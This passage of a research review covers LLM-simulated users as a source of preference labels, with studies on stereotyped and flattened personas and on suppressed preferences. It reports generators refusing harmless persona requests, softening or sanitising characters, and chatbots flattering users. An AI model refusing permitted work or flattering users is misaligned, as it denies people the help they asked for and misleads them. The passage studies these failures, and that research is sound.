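In the formula, the generator adds the same lean, g, to every profile, so the margin becomes d + s · (t_i + g). If g is 0.6, Tom's margin at full strength rises from −0.5 to +0.1, and he also picks A. The generator is following his profile faithfully, but it has already written its own preference into that profile.

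### Detail taken from real people

Invented detail adds no new information about a real person. If the generator is given only that someone is a 60-year-old man from Ohio, whatever it adds is a guess from those facts. The guess may help a model apply its existing associations with such men, but unlike the man's own answers, it cannot distinguish him from the others.

In *Leveraging Interview-Informed LLMs to Model Survey Responses* (2025), three chatbots received varying amounts of material from interviews with real people and answered a questionnaire as those people. More material made the simulated answers more varied, but they were always much less varied than the human ones.

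The chatbots' average answer to each question barely changed with the amount of personal information they were given. It was also more extreme than the average human answer, lower on questions people rated low and higher on questions they rated high. This pattern would arise if the chatbots had a strong default answer that personal information shifted only slightly, because simulated users who should be on the other side of the scale would end up on the default side.

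Raising the temperature, which makes a model's output more random, also increased the variety, but developers can't use random variation to learn who prefers what.

Li and colleagues' personas differed in format as well as invented content, so the narrative style might have caused some of the drift. *Text-Based Personas for Simulating User Privacy Decisions* (2026) suggests that format alone matters little, at least for accuracy. It rewrote the same real survey answers according to several theories of privacy behaviour, and on average the new versions predicted people's decisions no better than a plain narrative did.

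### How much a profile can explain

Simulated users with different profiles should make similar choices if the profiles have little to do with the question. In *Quantifying the Persona Effect in LLM Simulations*, Hu and Collier (2024) measured how much profiles matter using ten datasets in which people rated texts for qualities such as toxicity, politeness and irony. They predicted each rating from the annotator's characteristics, while allowing each text its own average rating. They report in their summary that these characteristics explained between 1.4% and 10.6% of the variation in ratings, although their table includes one value of 0.5%.

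Those percentages include variation between texts, since some texts are more toxic than others. For simulated users, the relevant quantity is disagreement over the same text. Persona variables explain roughly 1% to 15% of that disagreement, according to a recalculation from the published values. Seven of the ten datasets recorded only basic demographics, so a more detailed persona might explain more.

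If a profile explains 10% of the variance in people's ratings, the best linear predictions from it will have a standard deviation √0.10, or about 32%, of that of the real ratings. Even a perfect simulator that gave the expected rating for each profile would therefore produce ratings far more uniform than people's real ones.

Profiles are highly informative on some questions. In a 2012 American election survey, demographics, attitudes and habits together explained 72% of the variation in presidential votes. Hu and Collier used 21 questions from this survey, with two levels of persona detail, to compare language models with a linear regression trained on the real answers. The best large model, Tulu-2-dpo-70b, captured 81% of the variation that the regression explained. But where the regression explained less than 10% of the variation, the models' predictions were often unrelated to people's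 answers. Weak tastes apparently disappeared, so both causes may contribute on such questions.

*Unpacking Human Preference for LLMs* (2026) also provides direct evidence that preferences between chatbots vary with demographics. It compared the rankings that different groups of people produced. A model's rank within an age group differed from its overall rank by 2.8 places on average, compared with 1.5 for political affiliation and 1.3 for ethnicity. Small differences in opinion can change the order of closely matched models, so these figures don't measure how well age predicts an individual's choice. But a simulated population whose preferences didn't vary with age would miss a real difference between age groups.

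### Rerunning the judge without a persona

The simplest test is to repeat every comparison without the persona and count how often each simulated user's label differs from the one the generator gives by default. If they hardly ever differ, the personas have little effect on the labels, either because the profiles are uninformative or because the generator underuses them. Telling these apart requires some labels from the people the profiles describe, and a statistical model trained to predict those labels from the same profiles. If that model correctly predicts differences between people that the simulated users don't show, the generator is underusing the profiles.

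In *Probe What-If Worlds Before You Ship*, Zhu, Hou and colleagues (2026) tested a current model, GPT-5.6 Sol, with and without personas. In one experiment, 800 simulated professionals reviewed the record of a patient whom an AI assistant had wrongly marked as eligible for a clinical trial, and chose what to check first. The association between profession and choice (Cramér's V, which runs from 0 to 1) fell from 0.928 with personas to 0.063 without them. This drop was inevitable, since only a bookkeeping label separated the four groups once the personas were removed.

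Without personas, 58% to 63% of each group prioritised a complete eligibility check. With them, 99.5% of the simulated pharmacists put drug compatibility first, and every molecular specialist chose genetic evidence. A persona can therefore override a current model's default. But these personas specified each profession's responsibilities and review priorities, which came close to stating the answer. The disagreement was also mainly between professions. With each of the three generators tested, at least 97.5% of the pharmacists made the same choice. Zhu and colleagues have no answers from real pharmacists to compare with these results.

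In another experiment, simulated clients of an accounting firm judged revised versions of a contract. With personas, GPT-5.6 Sol accepted a version with new payment and liability terms 17.25 percentage points more often than one with only new liability terms. Without personas, it accepted the version with both 15.5 points less often. The prompts were also assembled differently in the two runs, so Zhu and colleagues do not attribute the reversal to the personas alone.

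Better predictions after adding a persona are equally hard to interpret. In one of Hu and Collier's toxicity datasets, adding persona details raised the share of variation in the annotations that Llama-2-70b's predictions explained from 17% to 40%, although the persona variables accounted for only about 3%. Most of the improvement probably came from something other than knowledge of the annotators, such as a clearer prompt.

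### Swapping personas

Giving the judge somebody else's persona controls for this, because the prompt keeps its form and only the person changes. He and colleagues made a similar swap, replacing an annotator's past judgements with other people's. The annotator's own examples helped only slightly, and other people's did not help.

Carelessly replacing a user's history can exaggerate the effect. In *Not Your Diary, Just Your Topic*, Romanova, Kiselev and colleagues (2026) trained a system to categorise news articles using a user's earlier articles, then replaced those earlier articles.

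| History supplied | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| The user's own | 79.4% |
| A similar user's | 75.8% |
| None | 74.5% |
| A random user's | 69.2% |
| None, in a system trained without histories | 77.1% |

Replacing a user's own history with a random user's lowered performance by 10.1 points, but having the user's own history improved it by only 2.3 points over a system trained to work without one. A random user's history usually covers different subjects, which lowers performance regardless of who wrote it. For users the system had not seen in training, the advantage of their own history over a similar user's fell to 0.65 points, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero.

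This sorting task involved no preferences, but the same problem could affect personas. Replacing a French pensioner with an American student changes far more than taste. Swaps between people of similar age and background would be more informative. *Less Is Personal* (2026) uses graded replacements of this kind, from records matched for content to whole profiles.

Even when swapping personas changes the choices, the change may be wrong. In *Persona Following Is Not Selective Control*, Ren, Zhang and colleagues (2026) altered only a persona's appetite for risk, but its choice between a bright orange and a muted grey phone case changed too. They then told five open models that the user had no preference on the unrelated attribute being tested, such as colour. The probability of the unrelated choice still shifted by more than 15 percentage points in 38% to 76% of the test scenarios, depending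 on the model. When the prompt stated a definite preference instead, shifts this large occurred in at most 3.6% of scenarios. Such spillover makes simulated users disagree more without making them more accurate.

### Changing the generator

Li and colleagues found that one model, Yi-34B, leaned clearly to the right in a simulated election while most others leaned left. If thin profiles were the only problem, different capable generators would make much the same choices from the same profiles, so this difference suggests that the generator's defaults also affect the results.

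Zhu and colleagues compared GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Gemini 3.7 Flash. In the clinical trial task, each profession's most common priority was the same across all three models, and all three preferred the combined contract revision. They agreed less on effect sizes. Revising both sets of terms raised acceptance over the original contract by 28.5 percentage points with GPT-5.6 Sol and 9.25 with Claude Opus 5.

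Agreement was weaker still for individual personas. In a study of prices for remote inspection services, GPT-5.6 Sol and the related model GPT-5.6 Luna simulated the same 1,000 customers. They chose the same step on a ten-step price scale in 27% of cases and were within one step in 72%.

Some of that difference could be random variation, which repeated runs can measure. Zhu and colleagues ran a workplace survey of 32 simulated workers three times on each of two older models. On a five-point scale, answers to the same question differed by an average of 0.19 points between runs of GPT-4.1-mini and 0.47 between runs of GPT-4o-mini. They differed by 0.75 between the two models, so the choice of generator changed the workers' answers more than random variation did.

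## Stereotyped and exaggerated preferences

A simulated population can disagree as much as real people do and still misrepresent them if most of its disagreement is between groups, such as liberals and conservatives, when most real disagreement is within those groups. This usually happens because the generator gives too much weight to a persona's group and too little to everything else about the person.

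### The same variance, divided differently

Variance measures how widely tastes are spread. When a population is made up of groups, its total variance is the variance between the groups' averages plus the average variance within them. Suppose two equal-sized groups compare responses A and B. Each person's taste is a number, positive if they prefer A, and tastes within each group follow a bell curve.

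| | Real people | Simulated users |
|---|---|---|
| Variance between groups | 10 | 60 |
| Variance within groups | 90 | 40 |
| Total variance | 100 | 100 |
| Share of group 1 that prefers A | 63% | 89% |
| Share of group 2 that prefers A | 37% | 11% |
| Share of everyone that prefers A | 50% | 50% |

The real groups' averages are about 3.2 (√10) above and below zero, and the standard deviation within each group is about 9.5 (√90). The simulated groups' averages are 7.7 above and below zero, and the standard deviation within each group is 6.3.

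A developer who checks only the total variance or the overall split will find nothing wrong. But a personalised reward model that receives the user's group will learn from the simulated labels that a member of group 1 has an 89% chance of preferring A, when the true figure is 63%. Its Bradley–Terry margin will be about 2.1 instead of 0.5. A chatbot that follows this model gives A to everyone in group 1, which is the wrong response for 37% of the real members, but a test on simulated users would show an error rate of only 11%.

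The reward model also learns how far to trust a person's own choices. Suppose Rosa belongs to group 1, and her few recorded choices suggest a taste of −10, with an error variance of 90. The best estimate of her taste is

(group average / variance within group + −10 / 90) / (1 / variance within group + 1 / 90)

This gives −3.4 with the real population's figures, so the model predicts B. With the simulated population's figures it gives +2.3, so the model predicts A, even though her own choices favour B. A model trained on the simulated users needs much stronger evidence before it treats anyone as an exception to their group.

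### How much a group explains

Chen, Zhu and Zheng (2026), in *When Synthetic Users Fail*, gave four models the demographic profiles of real people who had answered the American General Social Survey or the World Values Survey. They then calculated how much of the variation in answers each attribute explained. Political views explained about 10% of the variation in real Americans' attitudes to gender roles, but 60 to 69% in the models' answers. For confidence in banks, the figures were about 1.5% for real Americans and up to 67% for the models.

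Those are extreme cases. Excluding one run with mostly invalid answers, the median excess over the real figure was 3 to 14 percentage points, depending on the model, survey and prompt. Even so, the models exaggerated the gap between the highest and lowest groups by a factor of two to four. Someone using them to find the group that most favoured a position would have picked the wrong one in at least half of the cases.

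The models' knowledge of groups didn't help them predict individuals' answers. On the American survey, none did better than a table of the most common answer among people with similar demographics. On the World Values Survey, they were 14 to 22 points less accurate than such a table when asked for a single answer.

One likely cause of the exaggeration is that a model often gives a group's most common answer. If 63% of group 1 prefer A and the model answers A for every member, it turns a modest difference between groups into a complete one. *ChatGPT is not A Man but Das Man* (2025) reports this pattern for GPT-4 and Llama models on abortion and immigration. The models were much more likely than real members of a subgroup to give its majority opinion. The small Llama 8B was often less accurate but also less uniform. Favouring the most common answer can't be the whole explanation, since Chen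 and colleagues also found exaggeration when they asked models for the probability of every answer.

Simulated users can also understate differences between groups. In *How Well Do Large Language Models Capture Human Personality?* (2026), which covers political opinions and the visual appeal of websites, simulated answers were often very similar for groups whose human answers differed substantially. A developer therefore can't correct for stereotyping by shrinking all group differences by a fixed amount.

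### Measuring caricature

Simulated survey answers can be compared with real ones, but free text is harder to check. *CoMPosT* (Cheng, Piccardi and Yang, 2023) measures caricature in free text without using human answers. It defines caricature as text that is recognisably different from what the model writes for an unspecified person (individuation) and that dwells on the persona's supposed characteristics at the expense of the topic (exaggeration).

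GPT-4 wrote forum comments and interview answers for 15 personas, including a neutral one, "person". Most of the others were defined by a single trait, such as race, gender, age or political ideology. The forum topics came in pairs, one general and one specific, such as "cars" and "overcoming fear of driving". GPT-4 produced 100 texts for each combination of persona and topic.

Cheng and colleagues measured individuation by training a classifier to distinguish a persona's texts from the neutral person's texts on the same topic. The score is the classifier's accuracy on unseen texts, and 0.5 means it did no better than chance.

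To measure exaggeration, they also had GPT-4 write as the persona with no topic. They compared this text with the neutral person's text on the topic and found the words that distinguished the two. Those words define a scale from the topic to the persona. If s is the position of the persona's texts on the topic, d that of the neutral person's texts on the topic, and p that of the persona's texts with no topic, then

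exaggeration = (s − d) / (p − d)

A score of 0 means the persona writes about the topic as the neutral person does, and a score of 1 means the topic has made no difference to what the persona writes. With invented values of 0.3 for s, 0.1 for d and 0.5 for p, the score is 0.5.

The classifier could distinguish every persona from the neutral one, and in the interviews its average accuracy exceeded 0.95 for each. In the forum comments, the most exaggerated personas were non-binary, Black, Hispanic, Middle-Eastern and conservative. For instance, GPT-4 made the non-binary person write about identity when the topic was computers and electronics. Simulated participants in PRISM-X similarly repeated their profiles. General, uncontroversial topics such as health produced the most caricature and specific ones much less, so a simulated user may be less stereotyped when responding to a detailed request.

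A portrayal can score low and still be inaccurate. GPT-4's texts for "woman" scored low, but when given no topic, GPT-4 had the woman praise a new vacuum cleaner for making the housework easier. The score compares portrayals with GPT-4's default, so it cannot show whether real members of a group would have raised the same subjects.

### People with views unusual for their group

*Evaluating Large Language Model Biases in Persona-Steered Generation* (Liu, Diab and Fried, 2024) tested whether a model can play someone who disagrees with most of their group. Each persona combined a demographic label with an opinion, and the researchers used Pew polls to identify unusual combinations, such as a liberal who supports higher military spending. Such people are common, as 44.5% of the Americans who called themselves liberal or conservative held at least one of the ten beliefs most strongly associated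 with the other side.

Seven models each wrote 50 statements per persona. GPT-4 judged whether each statement supported the persona's stated opinion or the opposite one, and its judgments closely matched those of human workers on a sample of 1,200. Liu and colleagues define steerability as the share of statements that supported the stated opinion.

| Subject of the opinion | No demographic label | Opinion usual for the group | Opinion unusual for the group |
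|---|---|---|---|
| Politics | 91.6% | 92.5% | 75.9% |
| Race | 89.3% | 89.1% | 81.2% |
| Gender | 83.8% | 82.8% | 78.1% |

On average, steerability was 9.7 points lower for the unusual personas than for the usual ones. The first column matters most for simulated users. The models could express nearly all these political opinions when the prompt gave only the opinion. Adding a label that usually goes with the opposite view reduced their success by about 16 points, even though the prompt still stated the opinion.

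Liu and colleagues also compared models trained in different ways. Supervised fine-tuning teaches a model to imitate example answers. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) trains it on preference pairs without a separate reward model. They measured diversity as the average difference in meaning between statements written for the same persona.

| Final training | Steerability | Diversity, 7B and 70B models |
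|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning | 81.1% | 0.52 and 0.54 |
| DPO | 87.8% | 0.43 and 0.48 |
| Reinforcement learning from human feedback | 90.3% | 0.35 and 0.42 |

Models trained on preferences followed personas more reliably but wrote a narrower range of statements for each. Both differences make variation between personas a larger share of the total. GPT-3.5 was the most steerable model and had the lowest diversity, at 0.19. DPO and supervised fine-tuning provide the cleaner comparison, because the models trained with reinforcement learning also learned from different data. The reinforcement learning models' gains were largest for opinions associated with liberals and women.

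### Members of a group and outsiders

Wang, Morgenstern and Dickerson (2024) make the most direct comparison with people in *Large language models that replace human participants can harmfully misportray and flatten*. They recruited 3,200 Americans and covered 16 identities defined by race, gender, age or disability. Some participants answered as themselves, while others imitated a group they did not belong to. Four models, including GPT-4, answered the same questions after being told to speak from the perspective of each identity.

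Wang and colleagues call it misportrayal when a model's answers resemble outsiders' imitations of a group more than the members' own answers. They used six measures of similarity on each of the four models. When asked what life is like for the group in America, the models gave answers significantly closer to the imitations in 23 of 24 comparisons for White people, 18 for people with impaired vision and 16 for non-binary people. On political questions, the models misportrayed White people in 15 of 48 comparisons, but non-binary people in 32. Asked about immigration as someone with impaired vision, GPT-4 mentioned being unable to see images of crowds at the border.

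The researchers suggest this happens because writers seldom state their own identity, so text that names a group often comes from people outside it. This idea has some support, because the answers usually moved closer to those of real Black participants when the prompt used a name such as Darnell Pierre instead of "a Black man".

In checks like PERSONA's, where human workers imitate personas, the model and the workers may agree because both have an outsider's view of the group the persona belongs to.

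Wang and colleagues also found flattening, meaning that a model's simulated answers for a group varied less than the members' own answers. This held for all four models on nearly every measure. In 100 answers to a question, GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 typically covered only three of five possible positions. Raising the temperature did not solve the problem. At a temperature of 1.4, GPT-4 became incoherent, yet its answers still varied less in meaning than people's.

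Wang and colleagues argue that ordinary language-model training causes flattening because it rewards the likeliest text. That explanation is incomplete, because the standard training loss is lowest when a model reproduces the true proportions, such as a 60/40 split between two answers. Liu and colleagues found that preference-trained models produced less diverse output, which suggests that preference training also contributes.

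In *Beyond words*, Chulvi, Ángel Gonzalez and colleagues (2026) gave GPT-4o questionnaires on psychological needs and human values. They conclude that it applies consistent "implicit theories" about how a person with given characteristics would answer. The details here come from a summary, also titled *Beyond Words*, by Symanto, a company that uses AI to analyse conversations. GPT-4o played 7,290 personas, each with a personality profile as well as demographics. Its answers reproduced seven of the twelve conflicts between values that an established theory predicts, but not those involving social change and minority worldviews. It disproportionately associated women and non-binary people with benevolence and concern for others, while cultural background had almost no effect. Symanto gives no matching human figures for these attributes, so the size of the distortion is uncertain.

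### From opinions to choices between responses

Cheng et al., Liu et al. and, for the most part, Wang et al. studied generated text, while Chen et al. and Chulvi et al. studied survey answers. None of these experiments had simulated users choose between two chatbot responses, so the results may not carry over to that task. Liu et al. compared the opinion each model chose in a multiple-choice question with the one it expressed more reliably in writing. The two matched only 51.5% of the time, so two ways of eliciting opinions from the same model gave largely unrelated results.

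Judging a given text is closer to labelling a preference pair. Wang and colleagues asked participants and models whether short messages were toxic. They found no misportrayal on this more constrained task, and changing the identity made little difference to the answers. The 2026 results on websites also concern judgments of existing material, and the simulated groups there were often too similar. By contrast, nearly all the simulated pharmacists in Zhu and colleagues' study made the same choice, though their personas came close to specifying it.

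The evidence therefore does not show whether simulated preference labels exaggerate or understate group differences. A direct test would have real people and their simulated counterparts label the same pairs, then compare how much of the variation each attribute explains in the two sets of labels.

### Whether richer detail removes the stereotype

Cheng and colleagues suggest giving personas several characteristics to avoid caricature. More information sometimes helps. In Lee and colleagues' simulations of two national surveys on climate change, GPT-4 did better with psychological information relevant to the subject than with demographics alone, though disparities remained. Chen and colleagues tested only demographic personas, so their results aren't evidence against richer ones.

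Liu and colleagues' unusual personas are a small test of this defence, because the stated opinion is an individual detail that contradicts the group label. The texts generated for them used less stereotyped language than those for usual personas, with an average exaggeration score of 0.114 compared with 0.146. But on political subjects, about a quarter of the statements still did not support the stated opinion. Statements from the weakest model, a 7B model with only supervised fine-tuning, supported the opinion 86% of the time when the persona had no group label and 64% of the time when the label conflicted with the opinion, so the label evidently outweighed the detail in some cases.

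These older models had an easy task, since each persona had only two traits and one of them gave the answer. Newer models may follow such instructions better, but a detailed persona rarely includes the person's preference between two particular responses. For example, Denise, the invented widow from Ohio, distrusts sympathy that delays the point. A generator has to work out how that affects her choice between two answers about elderly care, whereas "Catholic widow, 58" immediately suggests a stereotype.

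Developers can check for this by removing the demographic line and labelling the pairs again. If Denise's choice changes on a question that her history settles, the generator was relying on the line. Leaving the line out permanently may reduce variety only slightly. Wang and colleagues found that short personal descriptions with details such as a pet's name or a favourite meal produced a wider range of answers than demographic labels in three of the four models tested. They did not compare that range with real people's answers, so the experiment does not show that such descriptions make simulated answers more accurate.

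## Preferences that safety-trained models do not voice

A generator may be able to work out what someone prefers and still not express it, because developers train chat models to be polite, harmless and balanced. Suppose that Viktor, a retired sergeant, shows a chatbot the speech he has written for his daughter's wedding. Response A tells him that the speech is twice as long as it should be and the jokes aren't funny. Response B praises its warmth and suggests a few cuts. Viktor prefers A because he likes blunt answers. His profile also mentions his contempt for his son-in-law's religion.

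The generator might refuse to play Viktor because of the remark about religion, and the dataset would then also lose his harmless preference for blunt answers. It might play a softer Viktor, who thanks the chatbot and asks for gentle suggestions. Or it might play him convincingly and still label B as the response he prefers.

### How the losses change the data

Suppose 30 of 100 users prefer the blunt answer, and the generator fails to voice that preference for 60% of them, or 18 people.

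| | Prefer blunt | Prefer mild | Share preferring blunt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real users | 30 | 70 | 30% |
| The 18 dropped after refusals | 12 | 70 | 15% |
| The 18 labelled as preferring mild | 12 | 88 | 12% |

The last two rows affect a personalised reward model very differently, even though they look similar. Suppose the profiles show which 30 users like bluntness. If the developer drops the 18, every remaining label in that group favours the blunt answer, and the model can still learn what the group wants. If the generator instead labels the 18 in favour of the mild answer, they are a majority of the group's 30 labels, so the model gives the mild answer to all 30 users.

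Dropping cases is more harmful than this if refusals depend on the profile. The 18 who are dropped may be the people with the strongest or least popular views, and the 12 who remain would then represent them badly.

In *Probing Persona-Dependent Preferences in Language Models* (2026), Google's Gemma-3-27B refused outright to play a sadistic character and described itself as "a harmless AI assistant". *Persistent Personas?* (2025) found that models playing personas refused more harmless requests than the same models without personas. In goal-oriented conversations, the models often stopped refusing and instead gave explanations like their default ones, which a developer could mistake for the persona's own view.

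Softening also occurs in groups. *From Tokens To Agents* (2026) cites studies in which simulated social media users drifted towards consensus, although real platforms are known for conflict. But models can also make people harsher. In *Generative Exaggeration in LLM Social Agents* (2025), models shown examples of a user's own posts, especially the larger models, often wrote replies more toxic than those examples. Without examples, they generally stayed polite. Prompting a model with real posts might therefore restore Viktor's bluntness or exaggerate it into abuse.

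### Playing villains

*Too Good to be Bad* (Yi, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) tested how well 18 models and model settings play unpleasant people. The researchers took 800 characters from 325 scenes, mostly from novels, and divided them equally among four moral levels. Each model received a character's profile, the scene and an instruction to perform as an expert actor.

Language models then listed every inconsistency with the character's traits and rated its severity from 1 to 5. The score is

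S = 5 − 0.5 · D − 0.1 · D_m + 0.15 · T

where D is the sum of the severity ratings, D_m is the highest single rating, and T is the number of turns the character speaks. A character with two inconsistencies, rated 3 and 1, over six turns would score 5 − 2 − 0.3 + 0.9 = 3.6.

| Level | Average score |
|---|---|
| 1: moral paragons, such as Jean Valjean | 3.21 |
| 2: flawed but good | 3.14 |
| 3: egoists | 2.71 |
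| 4: villains, such as Joffrey Baratheon | 2.62 |

Scores dropped most between flawed but good characters and egoists, so the models already struggled to play selfish characters and did only slightly worse with villains. Neither addressing the model as the character instead of as an actor nor letting it reason first made much difference. The bonus for longer dialogue is a weakness in the scoring, since four extra turns add 0.6 points, about as much as the gap between paragons and villains.

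Among villains' negative traits, hypocrisy, deceit and selfishness drew the largest average penalties, at 3.55, 3.54 and 3.52. Cruelty drew a smaller one, at 3.33. In one scene, two schemers were supposed to manipulate each other, but Claude Opus 4.1 had them trade insults and threats, so the portrayal failed despite its open hostility. Viktor's wish for frank criticism might similarly come out as rudeness.

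Yi and colleagues attribute the pattern to safety training, which discourages deceit and self-interest. Their trait scores only partly support this. Loyal villains drew a penalty of 3.74, higher than the penalty for any negative trait, and even loyal paragons (3.43) drew a higher penalty than cruel villains. The researchers also argue that strongly safety-trained models, such as Anthropic's Claude family, are disproportionately affected. In their results for seven models, each run with and without reasoning, the Claude models' scores fell by 0.64 to 0.81 points from paragons to villains, while the other models' scores fell by 0.46 to 0.75. The difference is small, the ranges overlap a lot, and the models differ in much more than their safety training.

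### The same model before and after preference training

*Identifying and Mitigating Bottlenecks in Role-Playing Agents* (Jun, Choi and colleagues, 2026) tests the cause better by comparing the same open model, OLMo 3.1 32B, before and after preference training with DPO. GPT-4o scored how faithfully each version played moral and immoral characters.

| Fidelity to the character | Moral | Immoral | Gap |
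|---|---|---|---|
| Before DPO | 15.88 | 13.44 | 2.44 |
| After DPO | 16.67 | 7.01 | 9.66 |

Before DPO, the difference in fidelity between moral and immoral characters was not statistically significant. After DPO, fidelity to immoral characters had fallen by almost half, while fidelity to moral ones had risen slightly. This is good evidence that preference training can cause the gap, although it comes from one model. Jun and colleagues add that immoral profiles contain more conflict and harm, which may make them harder to play regardless of training.

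Five models were worst at portraying characters' goals and moral values when these were immoral, but they portrayed traits such as extraversion fairly well. A simulated Viktor could therefore sound suitably gruff but express preferences that reflect the generator's values instead of his own. For preference data, this is worse than getting his tone wrong, because the label depends on what he wants.

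Fictional villains differ greatly from ordinary users with unpopular tastes, who may want blunt feedback, religious advice or a one-sided political answer but are not planning to deceive anybody. Playing a villain also requires a model to write his lines, whereas labelling a preference pair only requires it to predict a choice. A model that won't write a cruel speech might still correctly predict which speech a cruel man would choose, but neither experiment asked models to label pairs. The poor result for egoists is the most applicable to ordinary users, because wanting advice that puts one's own interests first is common and usually harmless.

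### Topics that only people raised

In PRISM-X, Kirk and colleagues grouped the opening messages of ordinary users and simulated users by topic. Some groups contained only human messages, including those on abortion, Israel and Palestine, and UK immigration. The simulated users favoured perennial policy debates, such as work–life balance, universal basic income and remote work. They did so even though one of the four trials asked every participant for a controversial subject.

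Kirk and colleagues suggest that safety-trained models avoid raising politically sensitive subjects. They did not test this explanation, and there are at least two others. Some topics that only humans raised, such as the assassination of the American activist Charlie Kirk, concerned events after GPT-4o's training data ended. The training cutoff can't explain why abortion was absent, but recent news may have prompted people to bring up old disputes over immigration or Israel. The researchers also ran GPT-4o at a temperature of 0.1, at which a model nearly always produces its most likely output, so abortion might never have appeared even if it was the second most likely topic for hundreds of personas.

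A model that avoids a topic doesn't necessarily mislabel preferences about it. When GPT-4o read the human conversations and ranked the chatbots, its accuracy did not differ significantly between the controversial trials and the other trials. The test was easy in one respect, though. The fine-tuned chatbots expressed opinions almost as readily as the other chatbots, so GPT-4o seldom had to side with an unpopular view to predict a ranking.

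The missing topics matter most when simulated users write the prompts as well as the labels. The data used to train a reward model would then contain no disagreement about abortion. Castricato and colleagues avoided this in PERSONA by taking their questions from real people, though they had GPT-4 filter the questions. Kirk and colleagues recommend starting simulated conversations from current news.

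### Mixtures of reward models

A user built from reward models, as in PersonalLLM, cannot refuse to play a part or tone down a message, because a reward model only outputs a score. But all such users may still prefer the milder response. If all ten component models score the mild answer to Viktor higher, no mixture of them will prefer the blunt one, as the earlier proof showed. This could well happen, because developers of reward models often aim for similar standards of politeness and harmlessness.

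The components can differ, however. Kirk and colleagues cite research showing that preference datasets reward different things. Reddit users prefer informal answers, for example, while PRISM's participants tend to dislike them. Reward models trained on different communities' preferences could therefore preserve some disagreement about style. They are less likely to preserve differences of opinion, because most of the reward models that Ghate and colleagues tested leaned the same way on questions about religion and national pride.

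Even if one of the ten models favours blunt answers, the simulated population may contain the wrong proportion of users like Viktor. With PersonalLLM's usual settings, most of each user's weight falls on a single model, and each of the ten is equally likely to dominate. Roughly a tenth of the users would then prefer blunt answers, whether the real share is 3% or 30%. A developer can check for missing preferences with little effort by counting the pairs on which all ten models agree and reading a sample of the responses they reject.

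### Recovering what is missing

The simplest remedy is to report refusals as missing data, by group and by topic, instead of dropping them. In the example with 18 refusals, 12 people chose the blunt answer and 70 chose the mild one. The true share preferring the blunt answer is therefore between 12%, if none of the missing 18 preferred it, and 30%, if all of them did. Dropping the refusals gives a single figure of 15%, which is more convenient but may be wrong.

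Studies differ in how they handle refusals. Models sometimes refused to edit offensive posts in *AI-Mediated Communication Can Steer Collective Opinion* (2026), which reports a refusal rate for each model. *Mitigating Social Desirability Bias in Random Silicon Sampling* (2025), a study of simulated survey answers, excludes non-answers such as "Refused" and rescales the rest to total 100%. It applies the same rule to the human answers, which keeps the comparison consistent but hides any difference in who declined to answer.

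Reporting only works for failures that a developer can detect. *Measuring & Mitigating Over-Alignment for LLMs in Multilingual Criminal Law Courts* (2026) had three language models check translations and summaries of court material. The models agreed almost perfectly on which outputs were refusals (kappa of about 0.98), but they could not consistently identify outputs that sanitised the material, so the researchers dropped the measure of sanitising.

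To find shifted labels, a developer needs some first-person labels, including enough from people with the disfavoured taste. Let h be the share of blunt-preferring people whom the simulator labels correctly, and f the share of everyone else whom it wrongly labels as preferring blunt answers. The true share can then be estimated as

true share = (observed share − f) / (h − f)

In the example, h is 0.4 and f is 0, so an observed 12% becomes 0.12 / 0.4 = 30%. This corrects the population total, but it doesn't reveal which 18 labels are wrong, so a personalised reward model would still learn from the errors.

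Changing the generator may help more. On Yi and colleagues' test, GLM-4.6 was the best model at playing villains, with a score of 2.96, and Qwen3-Max was the worst, with 2.33. A model's rank on a general chatbot leaderboard did not predict these results well, so developers have to test generators on the preferences they care about. Training a simulator on real people's choices addresses the cause more directly, provided that the training data records who chose what. The people must also have had a blunt or traditional answer to choose, which ordinary sampling from chatbots seldom provides.

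### Which preferences a model should serve

Researchers disagree about whether a personalised model should serve the preferences that safety training suppresses. One argument for recording them faithfully is that omitting them is also a moral decision, but one that nobody has to justify. *Longitudinal Monitoring of LLM Content Moderation of Social Issues* (2025) describes refusals as embedding moral judgements that a model learned or that its developers programmed into it. When a generator refuses to play a persona such as Viktor, its developer's judgement determines whose preferences someone else's dataset includes. Yi and colleagues add that models are less useful for social science, education and art if they can't portray the full range of human behaviour.

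The first reason for limits is harm to other people. *@GrokSet* (2026), a study of xAI's chatbot Grok on social media, counts copying a hostile user's tone as a safety failure. The user may well have preferred that reply, but other people read it too. Jun and colleagues warn that a malicious user could exploit a model that plays immoral characters more faithfully. They also note that their safety checks covered single lines of dialogue and would miss persuasion that builds over a long conversation.

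Some preferences may harm the user who holds them. Participants in PRISM-X rewarded flattery and companion-like behaviour. Kirk and colleagues cite evidence that flattery makes people behave less considerately and that companion-like chatbots can foster emotional attachment. These preferences are common, and safety-trained models voice them readily. A rule that limits only unpopular tastes would miss some of the preferences with the best-documented risks.

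Asking users where the limits should be is also difficult. In *Let Them Down Easy!* (2025), people reacted worst to direct refusals and least badly to partial help. How the chatbot responded explained about 22% of the variation in their judgements of what was ethically appropriate, while the user's intent, malicious or benign, explained 0.04%.

Most of these objections concern what a chatbot does with a preference, and a developer can record a preference without acting on it. Accurate records also make limits easier to justify, because anyone can see whom the limits affect. But someone could use a detailed dataset of preferences for abusive replies to train an abusive chatbot, so a developer can reasonably withhold that kind of data, as long as they say what is missing.

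Specific limits also preserve more of a persona than softening the whole character does. *RoleFUZZER* (2026), which tests whether models keep to assigned roles, includes a game villain who must stay menacing but may not voice hatred that mirrors real attacks on identity groups. He must also stop threatening the player as soon as the player signals real distress. A similar rule for Viktor would leave out his contempt for his son-in-law's religion but keep his opinion of the wedding speech.

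## Inferring a written profile from a person's real choices

For most of the simulated users described so far, a language model predicts a person's choices from a written profile. The reverse is to give a model a real person's choices and have it write a profile that would explain them. Those choices can reflect preferences that a safety-trained generator would not have produced, such as Viktor's liking for blunt answers. The profile can also be tested directly by checking whether it predicts other choices by the same person.

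### From choices to a profile

Ryan, Shaikh and colleagues built a system of this kind, SynthesizeMe, for *SynthesizeMe! Inducing Persona-Guided Prompts for Personalized Reward Models in LLMs*. Suppose that Idris, an invented user, has compared ten pairs of chatbot responses. When he asked how to fix a dripping tap, for example, he chose six numbered steps over two paragraphs about how taps work. The system uses seven of his choices to write the profile and holds out three to check it:

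1. The model reads a question and both responses, but nothing about Idris. It reasons about which response he might prefer and makes a prediction. For the tap, it predicts the numbered steps because he can follow them while working. The prediction is right, so the system keeps this explanation. It discards explanations that led to a wrong prediction.
2. The system repeats this for ten random selections of the seven choices. It tests how well each resulting set of explanations helps the model predict the three held-out choices, and keeps the best set.
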